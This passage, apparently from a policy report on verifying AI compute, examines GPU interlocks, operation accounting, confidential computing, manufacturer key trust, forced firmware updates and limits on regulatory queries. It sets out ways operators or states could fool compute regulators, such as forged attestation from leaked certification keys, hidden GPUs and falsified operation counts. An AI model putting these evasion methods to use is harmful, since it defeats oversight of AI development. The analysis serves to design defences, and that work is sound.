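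In the strongest version, all data and instructions enter and leave the GPU through an interlock, a component that the guarantee processor can read and control. The guarantee processor could then monitor which programs the GPU receives, what data goes in and out, and which other GPUs it exchanges data with. It could also repeat small, randomly chosen parts of the GPU's calculations to check the results.

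This could solve a problem that a counter on each GPU can't, which is to find out how much work went into one model. Petrie and Aarne outline a method:

1. Each GPU restarts with its memory empty, and its interlock begins a new session with a count of zero.
2. The interlock counts the GPU's operations. It could get these from counters, from the programs it sees or from power readings.
3. Whenever the GPU sends data to another GPU, the interlock attaches a list of every session that could have influenced the data, with the count for each.
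4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own list. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher count.

Suppose GPU A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to GPU B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. A's list then has 2,000 operations for itself and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. If the interlocks had passed on only a single total, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and got 5,000, counting its own operations twice. A list for a million GPUs would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data GPUs normally exchange.

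A company could still stop a run, save the weights and load them later as if they were new data. Petrie and Aarne would require the company either to get an auditor's approval for outside data or to wait before using it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait, a company would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ this way.

### Does FlexHEG need the tenant's unencrypted data?

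For most of these checks, it does. With confidential computing turned on (CC-On), an interlock outside the GPU would see the size and timing of encrypted messages but not the programs or data.

The manufacturer could put the interlock inside the GPU, after the point where the copy engines decrypt the data. Alternatively, the CVM could share its keys with the guarantee processor, which would decrypt everything, inspect it and re-encrypt it for the GPU. Either way, the guarantee processor would become part of the tenant's TEE, and the hospital group would want an attestation report from it before uploading any records. CC-On would also have to change before a plug-in device could read the GPU's memory directly, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge.

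Limiting the number of GPUs that work together requires less than accounting for all the work a chip does. The guarantee processors would create and distribute the encryption keys for traffic between GPUs, so they could withhold keys from any GPU outside the approved group. They wouldn't have to inspect the data, although they would have the keys to do so.

FlexHEG therefore gives at least one outside device access to a tenant's work, but keeps the work hidden from people, provided that the guarantee processor releases only the agreed result, such as "less than 10²⁵ operations". Petrie and colleagues promise that no information would leave without the device owner's permission and review. In a rented data centre, the owner is the operator, so the tenant would need this right instead, at least for reports about its own work.

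### Existing chips or new ones

The easiest place to add an interlock to existing machines is the network card, which operators can replace. Petrie and Aarne favour this option because the card handles the traffic between machines. But eight GPUs in one machine can exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the card, so a hidden job running only on those GPUs could escape the interlock.

An interlock closer to the chip would monitor more traffic but would have to handle much more data per second. On an H100, up to 128 gigabytes a second travel over PCIe, 900 over NVLink and about 3,000 between the processor and its memory. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of this traffic would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of the chip's own for PCIe, 3% for NVLink and 11% for memory.

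Building FlexHEG into the accelerator would require a new design. Based on figures in Petrie and Aarne, chips with FlexHEG would replace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work starts. In April 2026, Ansari still classed FlexHEG as needing research and development. An operator could use older chips for undeclared work until they are too slow to matter.

### Machines that nobody declared

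A regulator can't get reports from a machine that has no guarantee processor, or challenge a GPU that it doesn't know about. To find undeclared machines, the regulator has to compare the chips it has counted with the manufacturer's production and sales records. Ansari considers a chip registry feasible in the near term, since fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. Infrared images can also reveal the heat from undeclared data centres, and inspectors can look inside buildings.

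Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems with no settled design, but hopes that several imperfect checks together will be enough. For the 2,000 H100s, the regulator could use memory challenges for the idle GPUs, a meter on every machine, recomputation of the tenants' jobs, and sales records. None of these requires a new chip, and together they would have a good chance of exposing the 800 hidden GPUs that could reach 10²⁵ operations in a year. At a site with 10,000 GPUs and a limit of 10²⁴, the regulator would have to find 80 hidden GPUs, and nobody has shown that existing methods can do that.

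## Who has to be trusted, and who decides what may be asked?

The search for undeclared machines depends on the manufacturer's sales records, and most other checks depend on the manufacturer too. Nvidia certifies the keys in its GPUs, signs their firmware, publishes the reference values and runs NRAS, the verifier that applies them. A tenant who rents an H100 already accepts this reliance on Nvidia. If a regulator uses the same root of trust, a single failure at Nvidia could both expose the hospital group's records and invalidate the regulator's proof.

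*Double Blind Evals* (2026), which proposes a design for audits that keep both the model and the tests secret, treats trust in the manufacturer as unavoidable. Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers of AMD's or Intel's firmware from source code. Even if they could, they would still have to trust the manufacturer, because its root key signs the attestation.

### What a leaked key would do

The damage depends on which key leaks.

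| What leaks | What the holder could do to a tenant | What the holder could do to the regulator | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU's identity key | Pose as that GPU and receive the data meant for it | Make that GPU seem to be anywhere and in any mode | Revoke one certificate |
| A key that certifies GPUs | Pass off any machine as a genuine GPU | Invent any number of GPUs | Revoke the authority, then certify every genuine GPU again |
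| The key that signs firmware | Install firmware that copies data out of the GPU | Install firmware that reports false settings or totals | Switch to a spare key, if the chip has one |
| The verifier's signing key | Issue a pass for a machine that failed | The same | Replace the key and repeat the checks |

The identity key is used only for signing, and the GPU and the CVM agree on separate keys for the data each time they connect, so a thief couldn't use the identity key to read records that the hospital group had sent before the leak. But with the leaked key, the operator could put another device in the GPU's place, show the hospital group a forged report and receive the next batch of records.

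This has come close to happening with processors. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology for CVMs, reports that researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which signing keys are derived on one generation of AMD's server chips. AMD has patched the flaw they exploited first. Whoever holds such a secret can forge reports for any firmware version, so a regulator can't solve the problem by requiring the latest firmware. It has to reject the affected chips, but the reports don't show which chips those are.

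A certification key is far more useful to a thief. Suppose the operator has secretly sold 800 of its 2,000 H100s and holds a leaked certification key. It could create 800 new keys, certify them and answer every nonce, and the regulator would count 2,000 genuine GPUs. Nvidia would have to withdraw the authority's certificate, which would also invalidate the reports of all the genuine GPUs under it. Nvidia could then certify those GPUs again, because it keeps the public half of each identity key. If the GPUs used anonymous signatures, every one would have to enrol again, since nobody could tell the fake members from the real ones.

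Manufacturers guard these keys accordingly. AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules, devices that sign with a key without releasing it, and uses it only to sign one intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key certifies individual chips. This makes theft of the root key unlikely, but someone with the authority to request signatures could misuse the key without stealing it. Nvidia could limit this risk by publishing a list of all the certificates for a GPU model and closing the list when production ends, so that any certificate that appeared later would be suspect.

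### What a forced update would do

A government could get access to patient records without stealing anything, by ordering Nvidia to sign firmware that copies them from the GPU's memory to a place where the operator can read them. A security processor on the H100 checks firmware for Nvidia's signature before it starts, as Gu and colleagues describe, so the GPU would run this version. The GPU's measurements would change, but Nvidia also publishes the reference values, and NRAS would return a pass once Nvidia had added the new hash.

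The hospital group could refuse any version it hadn't approved itself. It would then notice the change, but it couldn't find out what the closed firmware did. It also couldn't refuse new versions for long, because ordinary security fixes arrive the same way.

An order of this kind could also falsify the regulator's proof. Firmware that halved the running total of operations would let a developer use twice the agreed amount of computing. Under a treaty, the government with power over Nvidia would have a motive to order this, because it could hide its own country's training runs. Its treaty partner would be checking American data centres with evidence from an American company. Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers headquartered in one country is probably unacceptable.

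*Double Blind Evals* argues that an operator can't vary the manufacturer's layer to target one victim, because that layer is the same for every user of the hardware. This argument is weaker against a manufacturer acting under orders. Each GPU has its own identity, so firmware that is identical everywhere could still contain an instruction that takes effect on only 200 particular chips.

Who controls the manufacturer also matters. In November 2026, Nvidia created the post of vice president for global intelligence and national security, and made both that post and the chief security officer report directly to its chief executive. According to Infobae, Reuters warned that such changes concentrate power in one person. Nvidia's board had set up its own committee on national security and export controls two weeks before these changes.

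### Two kinds of adversary

Companies that sell confidential computing assume the operator has something to lose. Gloria Z describes this operator as a dishonest business that wants to cut corners. Its administrators may misuse the host's software, but locked cages and cameras discourage employees from tampering with the machines, and customers would leave if they caught the operator spying.

A treaty may have to deal with a state that owns the building where the machines are housed and could have them for months before the first inspection. The state could also have laboratories, intelligence services and influence over manufacturers, and could replace any chips it ruined.

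Researchers have defeated current TEEs when they had physical access to the machines. The manufacturers don't claim to protect against such attacks, and respond that data centres should control who gets near the hardware. That doesn't help a regulator if the organisation it suspects is the one controlling access.

If a state extracted the keys from 100 H100s, it could keep the keys on a server in Johor and ship the GPUs to China. Every location check would still pass, and so would a count of GPUs by pseudonym. The timed memory and matrix puzzles might still reveal the deception, unless the state used other GPUs to solve them.

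Carelessness may be the more immediate danger. As an attacker, Gloria Z would first look for neglected updates, ignored revocations and hash checks that somebody had replaced with an empty test. A regulator that adopts commercial tools would therefore have to test how people use them.

### Depending less on one company

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) reports that Intel Trust Authority, an independent verifier, can check an Intel CVM and its Nvidia GPU together. Such a verifier still has to accept Nvidia's certificates, so it doesn't protect against a leaked certification key. The US government could also put pressure on both Intel and Nvidia.

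Setting up a verifier in another country is harder than it should be because each manufacturer has its own report format and method of checking reports. *TrustMee* (2026) proposes separate components to check each platform's reports. Only components signed by a trusted authority may fetch certificates online, so someone still has to choose that authority.

A second root of trust would protect against more attacks. A treaty body could certify the GPUs itself before they reached the data centre and store its certificates in a separate slot. Anyone trying to pass off nonexistent GPUs as real would then need the treaty body's key as well as Nvidia's. But Nvidia's firmware would handle both sets of keys on the chip, so a forced update could misuse both. To prevent that, the GPU would have to reject firmware unless the treaty body had also signed it. The open Caliptra design has room for a second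 firmware signature from the chip's owner, but giving that role to a treaty body is still only a proposal.

Outsiders can study open root-of-trust designs such as Caliptra and OpenTitan and look for flaws. Gloria Z was pessimistic about these designs until companies began to support them, and some are now in commercial products, including Chromebooks. But an open design doesn't show that the factory built the same circuit, and the rest of the accelerator's design is still closed. A manufacturer could let an auditor into the factory, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

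Gloria Z thinks the manufacturer's control over keys is the hardest problem and mentions one possible way around it. A physically unclonable function derives a chip's key from tiny accidental differences in its silicon, so the manufacturer never has to generate the key or put it on the chip. This would prevent copying, but a manufacturer could still certify keys for chips that don't exist.

Inspectors can detect declared GPUs that don't exist without trusting any key. If 800 of the 2,000 declared GPUs did not exist, an inspector who asked to see ten at random would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 20 were missing, the inspector would have to ask for about 280 to have a 95% chance. Inspectors could also have a laboratory compare a few chips with the manufacturer's design, but the manufacturer would have to publish that design.

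Physical inspection is the most mature of these remedies. US officials inspected Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in person before opening a criminal investigation in 2025, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery, though TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the rules. Inspections also create a risk for tenants, because inspectors who are allowed to open the machines could tamper with them.

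### Will customers pay for it?

Gloria Z argues that companies will fund much of this work to meet commercial demand for privacy. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have all designed private AI services around TEEs. To convince users that nobody can read their messages, such companies have to open their software to review, keep public logs and let users' apps check the attestation. An auditor could then use the same tools, and governments wouldn't have to force companies to build them.

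Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, extends the argument to trade. Foreign customers would be more willing to use American cloud services if they could check for themselves that the provider can't read their data. Importers of American chips could use attestation to show that they comply with export controls.

The argument is convincing for the software. A company that sells privacy has good reason to fix flaws in its measurements and make its builds reproducible, and a regulator would benefit from both. But the company's customers are buying protection from an ordinary operator. Gloria Z concedes that defending against a state adds little commercial value, and Ruiloba Portilla lists reduced performance among the reasons companies may choose weaker security.

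Customers also don't need proof that covers every GPU, so the hospital group won't pay more to prove what the other 1,800 did. Governments would probably have to pay for that proof, for a second root of trust and for chips that can withstand an attack by their owner.

### From location to usage

Whoever controls the firmware and the reporting service also influences what regulators can ask. In December 2025, Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as opt-in software that customers would install and manage. Less than a year later, it announced that the service would become compulsory for some customers, without any change to the chips.

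On ordinary machines, it would be just as easy to extend the questions from location to usage. Nvidia already has the utilisation data that the agent collects, so the only new step would be deciding who may see it.

To report usage with CC-On, Nvidia would have to change the firmware. It could turn on a counter for the tensor cores and add the total to the signed report. Operators would install the new version at the next reset, and NRAS would accept it. If the hospital group's software accepted every version that NRAS accepts and forwarded whole reports to the regulator, it would start sending usage data without anyone there having agreed to it.

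Lawmakers may also want chips to do more than report. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, originally wanted chips to report their location and not to start up without the right export licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, includes only the location check. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that he plans to propose the licence check in 2027, which would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before going online. Whoever issues the licences could then stop the hospital group's work, whereas a location check only gives a regulator evidence.

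### The dispute over back doors

US lawmakers from both parties support location checks, which they present as a remedy for smuggling. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act by November 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply with the measures, although its trade association had called them potentially infeasible. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

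In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denies that its chips contain any of the three. It argues that a built-in control would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. It compares building in a kill switch to selling a car while the dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia does not object to optional software that the user controls.

Its main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. Civil-liberties groups campaigned against it. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could keep the encryption and prevent the government from decrypting their calls, so investigators couldn't rely on the chip for access.

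A location check has little in common with the Clipper Chip, because nobody hands over a key that can decrypt a tenant's data. A forced firmware update is a closer match, because it could give a government access to the data without a second agency's agreement.

Nvidia's defence of optional software is also harder to reconcile with its conduct now that it plans to make some cloud providers install Fleet Intelligence. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls Nvidia's new openness to government export limits a notable shift.

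The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia sold to Chinese customers. In its statement, quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The statement didn't identify a flaw in the H20 itself.

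China restricted imports of the more powerful H200 in January 2026. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) mentions security as one suggested motive, along with support for Chinese chipmakers and bargaining over trade. The restrictions are therefore weak evidence of how seriously Beijing takes the risk of a back door.

TRT World reports that security specialists believe engineers can add location checks without compromising customers' confidentiality. That seems right for a simple timing check, but the report also says that Nvidia's location feature relies on its GPUs' confidential-computing functions, which foreign customers can't fully inspect. Nvidia can't prove its denial to them while the firmware is closed, and even a true denial would cover only today's firmware.

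A tenant such as a hospital group that must keep patient records in one country might welcome proof of where its GPUs are, but would gain nothing from a report on how busy they are. Gloria Z considers mass surveillance in the name of AI safety one of the worst possible outcomes, and suggests that auditors could also use attestation to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance.

### Keeping the list of questions short

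A fixed report format would prevent a GPU from including extra facts. To prove its location, the GPU only has to return a signature over the regulator's random number. If the manufacturer built that exchange into permanent circuits, no update could add a usage field or fix a mistake. Ruiloba Portilla identifies the inability to fix mistakes as the usual drawback of a hardware root of trust.

Even a fixed reply can carry a little hidden information. Many signature methods use a random number, and malicious firmware could choose that number so that the signature leaks a few bits of other data. A method that allows only one valid signature for each message would prevent this. The tenant's software would also have to reject every request outside the agreed list, because otherwise the manufacturer could add a new kind of request without changing the old one.

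If verifiers accepted only firmware listed in a transparency log, Nvidia couldn't secretly supply a special version to one data centre. Regulators would record their queries in a log too. To keep a test secret, a regulator could publish only the query's hash, then reveal the query a few months later. The log wouldn't stop a regulator from asking about utilisation, but the hospital group would eventually find out.

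Tenants could ask for earlier warning in their contracts. An operator might promise 60 days' notice before its GPUs respond to a new kind of query, which would give the hospital group time to move its work. The notice needn't reveal when the regulator will send a query. Notice would be much less useful if every provider had to answer the same queries, because the hospital group could then move its work only to its own machines.

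A stricter rule would require several signatures before a GPU accepted a new kind of question. The signers might be Nvidia, the regulator and an organisation that represents tenants. They would have to be independent of one another, unlike the two agencies that held the Clipper Chip's keys, which were both part of the same government. Any signer could then block a change, including an urgent security fix. Nvidia could still be allowed to issue fixes alone if they didn't alter the reports, but the other signers would need to see the source code to check that.

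None of these measures protects the data that Fleet Intelligence has already collected, so that protection has to come from the law. A statute could list the facts that BIS may request, forbid other agencies from using the answers, set a date for deleting them and let foreign tenants complain to an American court. Congress could amend the statute, and BIS could reinterpret it, as BIS has reinterpreted its rules on remote access. If the technical limits were also in place, a government that wanted to turn a location report into a usage report would have to change or reinterpret the law and persuade the other signers to approve new firmware.
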